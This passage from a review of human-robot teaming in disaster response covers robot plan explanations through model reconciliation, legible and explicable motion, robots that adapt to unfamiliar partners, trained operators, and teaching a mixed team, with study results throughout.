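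A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns more about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Somebody who knows neither rule will wonder why it tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. Telling her that it can't drive with its arm out answers her question until she learns that it also has to crouch. She doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so she now thinks the plan is missing a step. A slightly longer explanation, that driving requires a crouch and that tucking in the arm produces one, would still explain the plan whatever else she learned about the robot. Researchers call this a minimally monotonic explanation, and it makes more sense for people who will work beside the robot all day.

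The storeroom door is more worrying. It doesn't affect the robot's plan, but the commander uses the same map to direct people. She could hear a perfect explanation of the robot's route and then send a firefighter to a door that won't open. A team that relies on these explanations still needs someone to report hazards.

### Testing it on people

In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first of two experiments, 22 participants played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw two maps, the true one with the route drawn on it and a teammate's outdated one, and marked corrections on the teammate's map to justify the route.

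Twelve of the participants were told only to show that the route worked and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected both groups to be brief. People can evidently keep explanations minimal, but they prefer to give every difference when nothing limits them. The experiment doesn't show whether they would choose to explain a route by correcting a map, because the instructions told them to. Several participants added notes of their own, some of which compared the costs of different routes.

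In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw an outdated map and the robot's route, and had to judge whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points if they asked for an explanation, but none if they skipped the map. The robot's explanation was either minimal and complete, a list of every difference between their map and the robot's, or only enough to show that the route could be followed.

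People who asked for an explanation were overwhelmingly right about the route, and could usually tell when the robot had shown only that the route was workable. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. On average, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that matched people's expectations had a cost of 16 and needed none.

The participants were not as good at knowing when to ask. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people did not ask for an explanation about 40% of the time when the route was worse than the best one on their own map, and asked about a third of the time when it was already the best. The game's penalties may have made people cautious, but the results also suggest that they found it hard to work out the best route, which the theory assumes they can do perfectly. If the commander doesn't notice that a route is odd,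 she won't ask about it and her map will stay wrong.

The experimenters had also drawn the outdated maps themselves, so the software had an exact record of what each participant had wrong, but on a real site it would have to estimate this.

### Sixteen possible commanders

One way to guess is to allow for every belief the person might hold. In another example from the book, the robot stands at P1 and has to collect data at P5. The software is given the only four things the commander can be mistaken about: whether the path from P1 to P9 is clear, whether the path from P4 to P5 is clear, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. Each has two possible answers, so she could have any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 models.

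A conformant explanation works for all of them. In this example, it takes three corrections: the robot can't use its hands, clearing a passage requires hands, and the path from P1 to P9 is not clear. The commander already knew the second one.

The researchers measure how far an explanation can be relied on by its robustness:

**R(E) = the total probability of the models in which E makes the robot's plan optimal**

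If the sixteen models are equally likely and an explanation works in twelve of them, its robustness is 0.75. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1.

Checking the models one at a time is slow. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) shows that the software needs to check only the two extremes. In the most permissive model, every path the commander might think is clear is clear, and none of the doubtful requirements apply. In the strictest, all the doubtful paths are blocked and all the doubtful requirements apply. If the robot's plan works in the strictest model, it works in the other fifteen. If no plan beats it in the most permissive model, which allows the most alternatives, no plan beats it in the others.

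With sixteen possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for explaining the plan to each model separately. Five minutes is still a long time for a commander to wait for an explanation. A faster version guesses some of the person's beliefs and asks her whether the guesses are right. On 15 test problems, it found its first explanation in 2 to 26 seconds, asking up to four questions.

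Across those 15 problems, the conformant explanations contained 56 corrections, 25 of which concerned facts the person might already have known. Sreedharan and colleagues try to avoid unneeded corrections by having the robot first ask what the person knows. If the commander replies that she knows the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed, the plan may already look right to her and need no explanation. In their tests with simulated people, asking first reduced the corrections from 56 to 49 but took 25 questions. If a question takes as long to answer as a correction takes to hear, asking first takes more time overall.

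If the robot's questions reveal a false belief that happens to make its plan look right, the robot may also leave that belief uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people could see this as lying by omission. On a disaster site, it would be better to correct the belief, even if that makes the explanation longer.

### One explanation for several people

The same method works for a group, because software that can allow for sixteen possible commanders can also allow for two real people. The software treats anything they all believe as certain and anything only some of them believe as doubtful, then looks for one explanation that works for everyone.

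Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot that has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building and take them to P5. The commander outside wrongly thinks that the path from P1 to P9 is clear and the path from P2 to P3 is closed. The teammate makes both mistakes and also wrongly thinks that nobody can get from P4 to P5. As a result, the commander expects the robot to collect the tools at P10 and the teammate expects to hand them over at P9, but the robot plans to collect them at P4.

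Three corrections give the commander and the teammate the same understanding. Both need to hear about the path from P1 to P9 and the path from P2 to P3, but only the teammate needs to hear about the path from P4 to P5. If the robot sends all three corrections to both people at once, the commander hears one she doesn't need. To tailor the explanations, the robot would have to send two corrections to her and three to him, for a total of five messages instead of three.

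As a team grows and its members' beliefs differ more, each person has to listen to more corrections they don't need when one explanation covers everyone. Suppose that ten people share two mistakes and that each also has a different one of their own, all of which affect how the robot's plan looks. An explanation for everyone would contain 12 corrections, of which each person would need three. Counting each correction once per listener, the team would hear 120 corrections to receive the 30 it needed.

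The same plan may have several minimal explanations, so software that tailors an explanation to each person separately could give two colleagues different reasons for it. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that inconsistent explanations could confuse people and reduce their trust in the robot. They leave the choice of approach to the designer, who has to consider how the team works. A sensible compromise might be to broadcast the corrections that most people need and send the rest individually, though the software would need information about what each person believes. Sreedharan and colleagues chose the beliefs used in their demonstration and did not measure how well groups of people understood the result.

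### Spreading the explanation out

Someone who needs six corrections may struggle to take them in all at once. Another group at Arizona State ran two studies on how to divide up an explanation. Both measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task was.

In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) first asked people to help someone escape from an office building after an earthquake by telling that person what had changed, one fact at a time. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer why people preferred one order to another. The learned model matched 23 of 27 people's choices in new scenarios. The choices depended heavily on how much each new fact would change the listener's plan. In a good order, the plan changes smoothly, without swinging back and forth.

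They then tested the learned order in a maze that represented a damaged nuclear plant. New participants played the person trapped inside and learned which places were dangerous, one place at a time.

| Order of the warnings | Workload | Found the correct route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people's choices | 41.9 | 26 of 27 |
| Random | 52.5 | 41 of 48 |
| By distance from the starting point | 58.4 | 8 of 12 |

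The difference in workload was statistically significant, but Zakershahrak and colleagues used only 87 of 163 responses. They dropped people who failed a comprehension check or took more than four minutes, so some of the people who found the warnings hardest to follow may be missing from the figures.

An earlier study, *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019), gave the explanation in parts during the task. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. Their briefing deliberately left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants also solved puzzles, which were meant to keep them as busy as a real supervisor.

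Some participants got the whole explanation at the start and judged 80% of the actions correctly. Others got each part as the rover reached the steps it explained, and scored between 85% and 87%, depending on how the software divided the explanation. They also reported a lower workload overall (p = 0.0068), although the researchers had expected the interruptions to add time pressure. For a further group, the software split the explanation at random and spread the parts evenly over the rover's work, and this group scored 75%. Evidently, splitting up an explanation helps only if the parts arrive when they are relevant.

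The main benefit of explaining as the rover worked was less needless suspicion. Only two of the rover's actions were wrong, but people who got the explanation at the start questioned about seven, while those who got it during the work questioned about five. The study can't show whether the timing also helped people catch real faults, because the researchers kept only the 94 of 150 people who had spotted both wrong actions.

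Timing would matter to the shelter team too. If the robot announces, as it turns towards the charger, that it is going to recharge, the medic can decide then whether to fetch the blankets herself. If it had told her an hour earlier, she would have had no reason to remember it.

### Working from the person's question

These methods all start with an estimate of what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the person's mistake from their question. The robot is a wheelchair with an arm, designed for people with severe motor impairments, and the user shares control of it.

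Suppose the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup. The language model picks out the action and the object, then compares them with the robot's records in this order:

1. Does the robot's database contain this kind of object at all?
2. Can the robot already do what the user is asking about? If so, there is no real disagreement.
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is something blocking the action, such as a door that has to be open first? If nothing is, the software concludes that the robot has never learned the action.

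The robot then explains the first mismatch the software finds. The software matches by meaning, so it can recognise the "greenish cup" as the green mug in its records. The user can also correct those records. If the robot won't open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open, she can tell it that the drawer is closed, and the software updates the record. Most work on model reconciliation assumes the robot's model is correct, but a robot's map of a collapsing building will sometimes be wrong.

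Besch and colleagues tested the software on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had not located an object. It correctly identified what was blocking an action 78.8% of the time, and correctly suggested how to move the robot for a better view 78.1% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on blocked actions from 78.8% to 92.4%. Without the robot's records, the same model did much worse when given only the camera image and the question. The model was a small one that ran on a workstation beside the robot, and a larger one might well make fewer mistakes.

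Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. The software also explains why the robot can't do something, whereas the shelter team mostly asks why it chose one route over another. The researchers plan to add explanations of that kind. Arguing back would also need more care on a disaster site, because a wheelchair user can usually see the drawer, but a volunteer who insists that a passage is clear may be remembering how it looked before the last aftershock.

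### What the robot has to know about each person

An explanation helps only if it corrects something the person has wrong, so this approach depends on how well the software can guess what people think. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that in search and rescue the guess is often easy, because everyone starts with the same blueprint of the building. That is reasonable for a commander at the start of an operation, but less so as she hears things over the radio that never reach the robot. It also doesn't help with a volunteer who never saw the blueprint.

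Allowing for uncertainty about a person's beliefs makes the software's guess safer, but it is still a guess. A conformant explanation is reliable only if the person's real beliefs are among those the software considers. Each doubtful fact doubles the number of possible models of those beliefs, so four doubtful facts give 16 models and ten give 1,024. The software could treat every fact as doubtful, but Sreedharan and colleagues concede in their book that the explanations would then probably not be concise, and brevity was the reason for using the method. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also represents the person's beliefs by a probability distribution, and treats only the robot's own knowledge as certain. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and they have little to base them on when the person is a stranger who arrived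 ten minutes ago.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to choose explanations without describing people's beliefs. As the book describes the approach, software learns from people's feedback which of the robot's steps make sense to them after which messages. It then looks for the least burdensome set of messages that should make every step of a new plan acceptable. This works if the next user thinks much as the earlier ones did. That assumption fails in a mixed team, where messages that satisfied a hundred firefighters may mean little to a schoolteacher.

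For strangers, the book suggests a more promising approach, which is to invite the person to name the plan she expected and assume that she has a simplified version of the robot's model, with some facts missing. If she asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, the software only has to find the missing facts that rule the corridor out. It doesn't need to know much about her other beliefs, so it can use the same approach with a surgeon or a schoolteacher. If she has a fact wrong, rather than missing, the robot's own plan may still look impossible to her, and she will have to ask about that too.

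This reply, like the one from Besch and colleagues, depends on people asking, and the participants who played the commander often didn't. The volunteer who stacked panels where the robot makes its detour didn't ask because he thought he knew which way the robot would go.

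## Asking less of the people: readable behaviour, adaptive robots and trained operators

The volunteer who stacked panels in the robot's way would not have needed a lesson or an explanation if the robot had made its route obvious or learned to work around him, or if an operator had told him where to put the panels. Any of these would spare most of the team from learning the robot's objectives, because engineers or an operator would do the work instead. This is attractive when the team has only just met and has shelters to build.

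### A robot that is easy to read

Legible behaviour lets an observer quickly tell which goal the robot is pursuing. It is especially useful because the observer needs no preparation. People already guess colleagues' next actions from their movements, so a volunteer who has just arrived should be able to read the robot as well as one who has been there for hours.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish legible motion from predictable motion, using handwriting as a comparison. A person's everyday scrawl is what her friends expect, but that doesn't make it easy to read. Likewise, a robot that takes the shortest path moves as people would expect if they knew its goal, but someone who doesn't know the goal may not be able to work it out until the robot is nearly there.

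Their model assumes that observers expect the robot to be efficient, and so favour the goals for which its path makes sense:

**P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−extra cost)**

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The extra cost is how much more the whole trip to that goal would cost, given the path so far, than the best trip from the start. A path is legible if the true goal becomes probable early. For a robot that moves in steps, the measure is:

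**legibility = Σ P(true goal | path up to step t) × (T − t) ÷ Σ (T − t)**

T is the total number of steps, so the earliest steps count most. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same kind of measure.

Suppose the robot leaves its depot for the shelter, which is six squares north and three east. The medic, another possible destination, is six squares north and three west. Either trip takes nine steps, whatever the order of the moves. If the robot goes north first, it could be heading for either place until it turns. If its first step is east, a trip to the medic would take two steps more than necessary.

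| Steps taken | Probability of the shelter, going north first | Probability of the shelter, going east first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 6 | 50% | over 99% |
| 7 | 88% | over 99% |
| Legibility of the whole trip | 0.53 | 0.97 |

In this example the readable route is no longer than the other, but often the readable route is worse for the robot. If the first square to the east is covered in rubble, the robot loses 3 points by going that way.

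*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that her map doesn't show. It takes a less efficient route over some of them to keep away from rooms she might think it is heading for. Across nine kinds of standard planning problem, choosing the most legible of up to 200 plans raised the legibility score by 54% on average but doubled the length of the plan. In two kinds of problem, the plans grew to between three and six times the shortest length because adding pointless loops could raise the score. With a mild penalty for length, the gain in legibility fell to 16% and the plans were 36% longer than the shortest. With a stronger penalty, the plans were as short as possible but hardly any more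 legible. These scores come from a model of the observer, and Persiani and Hellström have not yet tested the plans on people.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested legible movements with 432 people recruited online. Some of them watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which. On a score combining speed and accuracy, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5.

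One reason may be that people disagree about what an efficient robot would do. When the researchers asked five people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, while another expected it to push against that object for support. The legibility formula needs a single idea of efficiency, and a team of firefighters and schoolteachers is unlikely to share one.

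Exaggerating the movement helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the path bent further away from the wrong object, then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa showed another 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme bend were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

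### A robot that does what people expect

Often the team already knows the robot's goal, because somebody has just asked it for blankets, and what puzzles people is the route. Explicable planning deals with this by having the robot choose a plan close to the one they expect. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) has the robot look for the plan with the lowest value of

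**cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects**

where α sets how much the robot will give up in order to match expectations. Take the medic who expects the robot to come straight back. On balance, the two-step detour to the charger gains the robot 1.5 points. If each unexpected step adds one to the distance, the robot will skip the charger whenever 2α is more than 1.5, so at any α above 0.75.

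The robot brings the medic her blankets without surprising her, but it has less charge left for its next trip. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) notes that an explicable plan has to work in the robot's own model but may no longer be optimal there. In Chakraborti and colleagues' mock search-and-rescue task, the plan cost of explicable plans was nearly three times that of the robot's optimal ones.

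As with explanations, the robot needs a model of what each person expects, and members of a mixed team may need opposite kinds of behaviour. An exaggerated path could help a volunteer who doesn't know where the robot is going, but it will seem odd to the medic, who does.

### Does a readable teammate help the team?

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested legible behaviour in simulated teams of two. The leader knew the order in which the team had to deal with its targets, and the follower had to work it out by watching the leader. Some leaders took the actions that were best for the task, while others chose actions that made the next target clear.

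In the foraging task, the pair had to collect six items, and it took both of them to pick up each one. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes, and discarded a few faulty runs. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two they were about level, taking 38 steps instead of 39 on the 5 × 5 grid and 54 instead of 55 on the 8 × 8. Followers of a legible leader identified each item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 × 8, and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger grids, probably because the leader had more room to choose a route that showed which item it was heading for.

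The second task was a pursuit, in which two hunters had to surround seven prey that ran away. Faria and colleagues ran 200 simulations per condition on each of three grids. On the 10 × 10 grid, legible leaders cut the average total from about 113 steps to 90. On the two larger grids they made no difference to the total, which was about 135 steps on one and 315 on the other. Faria and colleagues suggest that when a leader spends time signalling, the prey have more time to bunch together. An emergency team could have the same problem, since a fire may spread while the robot takes a longer route to signal its objective.

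The researchers recommend legible behaviour for ad hoc teams, where a newcomer has to work out what everyone is doing. But all the followers in these experiments were software agents that kept watching the leader and used Bayesian inference to update their estimates of the next target, which is roughly what a legible leader needs its followers to do. A volunteer holding up a shelter wall glances at the robot now and then, and may not think about its route at all. The results show that legible behaviour can help a team whose members draw the right inferences, but the experiments did not test how many tired people would draw them.

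### Clear from here, confusing from there

How easily people can read a robot's movement can depend on where they stand. If the robot bends its path to the right, someone facing it sees the bend, but someone off to the side is looking along the line of the movement and barely notices it. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore calculate legibility from the path as it appears in the observer's field of view. In their test, which used videos of a simulated robot arm, people guessed the right object 44% of the time when the software had designed the movement for their viewpoint, compared with 20% when it had assumed an observer who could see everything.

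More than half of the guesses were still wrong, and Nikolaidis and colleagues concede that for some viewpoints changing the arm's motion may not be enough. Some paths also misled people. In another of their tests, people watched a moving dot from the side, so that objects farther away looked higher. The dot rose to show it was going to the far object, then dropped to reach it, and several people thought it had changed its mind.

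Designing a robot's movement for one person's view can make it harder for others to read. A rise in its path is clear from the side, but someone directly above can't see it. Walls and debris can also hide the movement. If the shelter robot makes its informative turn east behind a collapsed wall, a volunteer on the other side sees it only once it is heading north, which doesn't show where it is going.

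Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, measured this effect in simulation. For an observer who could see only part of the area, the path that was most legible to someone who could see all of it scored 0.333, while a straight line scored 0.440, because the first path curved out of the observer's sight. A planner that accounted for what the observer could see scored 0.452, barely better than the straight line. It can also plan for several observers at once, but it has to know what each can see, and it assumes that they stay where they are. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more modest aim for people with a partial view, which is to narrow the possible goals to a fixed number instead of singling one out.

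### When the objective is a trade-off

The team may lack information it needs even when the robot's behaviour is perfectly legible. A volunteer can know that the robot is going to the shelter without knowing whether it will cross the bank of debris where she is kneeling. That depends on how the robot weighs crossing rubble against taking extra steps, which people can't infer from a single destination.

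Researchers can choose more useful information for the robot to signal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots that signal where they are going with ones that signal which side they will pass on. The passing side is closer to what the kneeling volunteer needs to know, but she has her back to the robot and would have to notice the signal each time.

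Faria and colleagues' definition of legibility could in principle cover trade-offs. Their leader compares reward functions rather than places, and prefers actions that are likely under its own reward function and unlikely under the others on a list. To show that a patch of rubble has a penalty of 3 rather than 10, the shelter robot would have to find a patch with a four-step detour and drive across the rubble instead. It would be giving this demonstration during a delivery, and only people who happened to be looking would see it.

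More seriously, behaviour designed to reveal a destination can mislead people about the weights. Suppose the robot goes east first, over a patch of rubble, to show that it is heading for the shelter, when it could have gone north first in the same number of steps and crossed no rubble. The routes differ only in that patch, so someone who has learned to infer the robot's objectives from its routes would conclude that it has no penalty for crossing rubble. People who learn from demonstrations assume that the robot always takes its best path, and that assumption is wrong when the robot exaggerates its route to signal where it is going.

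### A robot that adapts to strangers

Robots can also do the learning, which is the aim of research on ad hoc teamwork. In 2010, Stone and colleagues set out the challenge of cooperating with teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. In an emergency team, a stranger could then start work and let the robot adjust to her, whatever her profession.

Many later methods train the machine with a large and varied population of simulated partners. Some produce one policy that works tolerably well with all of them. Others produce several policies, then use Bayesian inference to pick the one that best suits the partner's behaviour. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, object that such a machine usually learns one task and learns nothing about the individual partner that it could use in another. Their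 method estimates the partner's capabilities, because these stay the same from task to task.

Suppose a volunteer walks past a heavy panel and leaves it for the robot. He may be unable to lift it, or he may just prefer to do something else first. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The robot records how the two of them carried out a whole task.
2. It generates hundreds of guesses about his abilities. Each guess is a list of yes-or-no answers, such as whether he can lift a panel or climb rubble.
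3. For each guess, it plans how the pair would have done the task if the guess were true.
4. It keeps the guesses whose plans look enough like what happened.
5. It assumes that he has an ability if more than half of the guesses it kept include it, and plans the next task accordingly.

In a simulated household, the robot had to work out which of 20 possible abilities its simulated partner had, and it was right about nearly all of them after five tasks. At first the partner had to correct about three-quarters of the robot's actions. By the end, the share had fallen below 30% for a partner who could do most things and below 5% for one who could do few.

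In a simulated cooking game, the robot got better at estimating what its partner could do and expected fewer impossible actions, but with two of the three kinds of partner it needed almost as much correction as before. There are several good ways to make the same dish, so knowing a partner's abilities isn't enough to predict which way they will choose.

People were even harder to work out. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people, each of whom had to play without certain abilities, and analysed the recordings afterwards. The original method often learned nothing, because people didn't play as its planner predicted. A revised version, which compared each guess with up to 50 plans, got 27% to 39% of the abilities wrong, compared with 46% to 75% for the original. This is a clear improvement, but the results are still not impressive. For players who couldn't handle vegetables,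 the revised method got 29% of the abilities wrong. A robot that assumed these players could do everything would have got 30% wrong, because they lacked three of the ten abilities.

The method also works only for pairs, because the robot has to plan for everybody at once. If the robot and each partner have ten possible actions, the robot must consider 100 combinations at every step with one partner and a million with five.

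People still need to understand a robot that adapts to them. Tisnikar and colleagues assume that the human partner knows what the robot can do and can correct it when their plans clash. In the games with people, the screen showed the robot's next action so that the player could overrule it. A volunteer at a disaster site would need some equivalent, and would need to know the robot well enough to judge whether its plan was good.

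Adapting can even make the robot harder to predict. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) warn that systems which adjust to their social surroundings are less predictable and harder to control. Suppose the robot detects that one volunteer can't climb rubble, and starts carrying his panels across a bank it has avoided all morning. This helps him but endangers a colleague who chose to work on the bank because the robot never went there. She had learned its habits correctly, but had no way of seeing why they changed.

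### An operator for the robot

The simplest arrangement is to send the robot with a trained operator. Everyone else follows a few rules, such as keeping clear of the robot and making requests through the operator. The training can take place at a base weeks before the disaster, which leaves time for a full course of demonstrations and tests. Only the operator has to pass, regardless of who else joins the response.

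An operator can also handle things the reward function leaves out, such as how urgently the medic needs a delivery. If the medic radios, the operator can cancel the robot's detour to the charger. Rules about keeping clear of the robot also protect people who might otherwise trust it too readily.

Rescuers in Venezuela worked in roughly this way with their snake-shaped robots, though one disaster isn't enough evidence of how emergency services generally operate. Steering a robot remotely also has limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who write about military robots, give three reasons for wanting machines that can act alone: the radio link may fail, especially indoors or in a tunnel; events may move too fast for a person to respond; and there may be more robots than the available people can steer. Losing the radio link is an obvious danger in a collapsed building, and any team with several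 robots and one operator would have too few people to steer them.

A partial solution is for the operator to make some decisions in advance, which van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. In their example, someone decides before a surveillance flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone keeps to that limit. The shelter robot's operator could similarly mark the banks where people are working as off limits. Deciding early allows more time for thought but relies on older information. If a volunteer moves to a new bank five minutes after the robot sets off, that bank won't be marked. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend combining prior control with the ability to step in at the last minute.

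They explored these ideas with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots searched for victims. Some soldiers said control over the robots was important but should not add to their workload, for instance by making them approve many of a robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. This was a small exercise to gather opinions for a design, and it didn't measure whether any arrangement worked better than another. It does suggest that trained people can have the same difficulty as the volunteers, since they too have to guess what an unseen robot is doing.

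Overloading an operator is particularly dangerous when the robot runs itself most of the time and hands over control only when something goes wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver takes the blame for what follows despite lacking the time or information to prevent it. An operator watching four other robots when the fifth reaches an occupied bank of debris would be in much the same position.

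The rules for everyone else are also hard to apply. The volunteer who stacked his panels beside the rubble was already trying to keep clear, so telling him again wouldn't have helped. The rule works if the operator marks out where the robot will go, for example with a taped-off lane that it never leaves, but the robot is then less free to choose its route, which is part of what made it useful. The medic can't keep clear of the robot because its job is to bring things to her.

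If the operator is hurt, called away or cut off by a wall that blocks the signal, the team has a moving robot and nobody to ask about it. People then need to know whether it will stop where it is, turn back or carry on with its last job. Somebody could tell the whole team this one fact before the work starts.

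## Whether one lesson can serve a mixed team

An operator can tell ten people at once what the robot will do if its radio link fails, because the answer fits in a sentence and everyone needs it. A course of demonstrations and tests is harder to share. After seeing a single detour, one volunteer may understand how strongly the robot avoids rubble, while another may need three more demonstrations and a correction.

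A shared lesson can save an emergency team time, but individual lessons can be fitted to each learner. Lee and colleagues reduced people's errors by aiming each remedial demonstration at the mistake one person had just made. When three people in a shared lesson make different mistakes, the teacher has to decide whose to correct. Computer scientists have worked out some conditions under which a shared lesson can succeed, and Jayaraman and colleagues have tried several versions on simulated teams.

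### Teaching a thousand learners at once

In 2017, Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, asked how long a lesson has to be if a whole class gets the same one and nobody may fail. Their learners are simple statistical programs, and one of their cases takes only a little arithmetic. Each learner has to learn a number whose true value is 1. The teacher shows n examples, all with the value y, and each learner arrives at

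**estimate = n × y ÷ (n + λ)**

where λ (lambda) measures how cautious the learner is. A trusting learner, with a λ of 0.1, gets the right answer from a single example with the value 1.1. A cautious one, with a λ of 10, needs a single example with the value 11. If the teacher swaps the two lessons, the trusting learner's estimate is 10 and the cautious learner's is 0.1. No shared lesson of any length makes both of them exactly right, because for any n they need different values of y.

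Zhu and colleagues therefore allow small errors and look for the shortest lesson that keeps even the worst learner within a set limit. If the limit is 0.1, the teacher needs 45 examples with a value of about 1.1. The trusting learner then ends at 1.10 and the cautious one at 0.90. The length of the lesson depends on how far apart the two most extreme learners are, not on the number of learners between them, so a class of 1,000 with the same extremes also needs 45 examples.

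The teacher can do better by dividing the class:

| How the teacher divides 1,000 learners | Examples needed in total |
|---|---|
| One class | 45 |
| 12 groups of similar learners, with the best boundaries | 12 |
| About 20 equal groups of similar learners | 21 |
| A separate lesson for each learner | 1,000 |

Dividing the class at random is a bad idea because each group still contains nearly the full range of learners and needs about as many examples as the whole class. An improvised team that split up by who was standing together would probably be dividing itself almost at random.

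By the same formula, individual lessons can take fewer examples when the team is small. Three learners with λ values of 0.1, 1 and 10 would still need 45 shared examples, but only one each if taught separately. Sharing helps most when learners are numerous or similar, and a rescue team may be small and varied. Zhu and colleagues don't suggest that real students are this simple, and a robot's reward function is more than one number, so the figures themselves don't apply to rescue teams.

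A teacher who can't satisfy everyone can aim at the worst learner or, as *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes, minimise the average error, with each kind of learner weighted by how common it is. Zhu and colleagues also mention giving up on a small fraction of the class, which shortens the lesson but which they call "ethically questionable". Minimising the average error and giving up on some learners are both hard to defend around a moving robot, because the volunteer kneeling on the bank of debris is no safer when her colleagues understand the robot well.

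### Fast learners and slow ones

Zhu and colleagues' teacher plans the whole lesson in advance. Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, let the teacher choose each example after seeing what the class made of the last one. Their learners differ in what they believe at the start and in their learning rate, which sets how far an example moves them. For the part of a learner's belief that an example addresses, the effect is

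**new error = (1 − learning rate × strength of the example) × old error**

Suppose the slowest learner has a rate of 0.1 and the teacher uses an example with a strength of 10, which removes that learner's error. A learner with a rate of 0.2 overshoots and ends up just as wrong in the opposite direction, while one with a rate of 0.3 ends up twice as wrong as before. The volunteer who saw one detour and decided that the robot never crosses rubble made a similar mistake by concluding too much from a good example.

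The teacher can avoid this with weaker examples. A strength of 3.3 suits the fastest of these three learners but leaves the slowest with two-thirds of her error. The whole class still learns eventually, so in this model different learning rates slow shared teaching but don't prevent it. Yeo and colleagues suggest grouping learners whose rates differ by at most a factor of two, so that the teacher can use strong examples without increasing anyone's error.

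To decide how finely to divide a class, they add up two costs:

**cost = examples the teacher gives + v × examples the average learner sees**

The best way to divide a class depends on v, which is how much the learners' time matters compared with the teacher's. One big class is best if only the teacher's time matters, and separate lessons are best if only the learners' time matters. Between these extremes, dividing the class into groups of similar learners is usually best, especially when the class is varied.

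In one test, Yeo and colleagues built 60 simulated learners from the mistakes that online workers had made in telling butterflies from moths. When the whole class shared a lesson, the teacher began with a picture of a tiger moth. This helped the learners who mistook tiger moths for butterflies, but those who mistook certain butterflies for moths would have learned more from a picture of a butterfly. Grouping the learners by their type of mistake added only a few pictures to the number the teacher had to show and cut considerably more from the number the average learner had to see.

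A rescue team could group people by their mistakes more easily than by how fast they learn. One wrong test answer shows that a volunteer expects the robot to cross an area that it actually goes around, while estimating her learning rate would take several lessons.

### When no shared demonstration will do

In both of these studies, the teacher can show learners the right answer directly, but people watching a robot see only its behaviour and have to infer the reward function behind it. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, prove that a shared lesson can then fail however many demonstrations the teacher gives. Two learners can share a lesson only if the true reward function would give both the same best policy. Lopes and Melo claimed in 2019 that this condition is also sufficient, but in 2021 they described it only as necessary.

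One example is a class of people relearning how to brush their teeth. Some can hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time, and some can't. They all want clean teeth, but the best order of actions differs between the two groups, so a demonstration designed for one group misleads the other.

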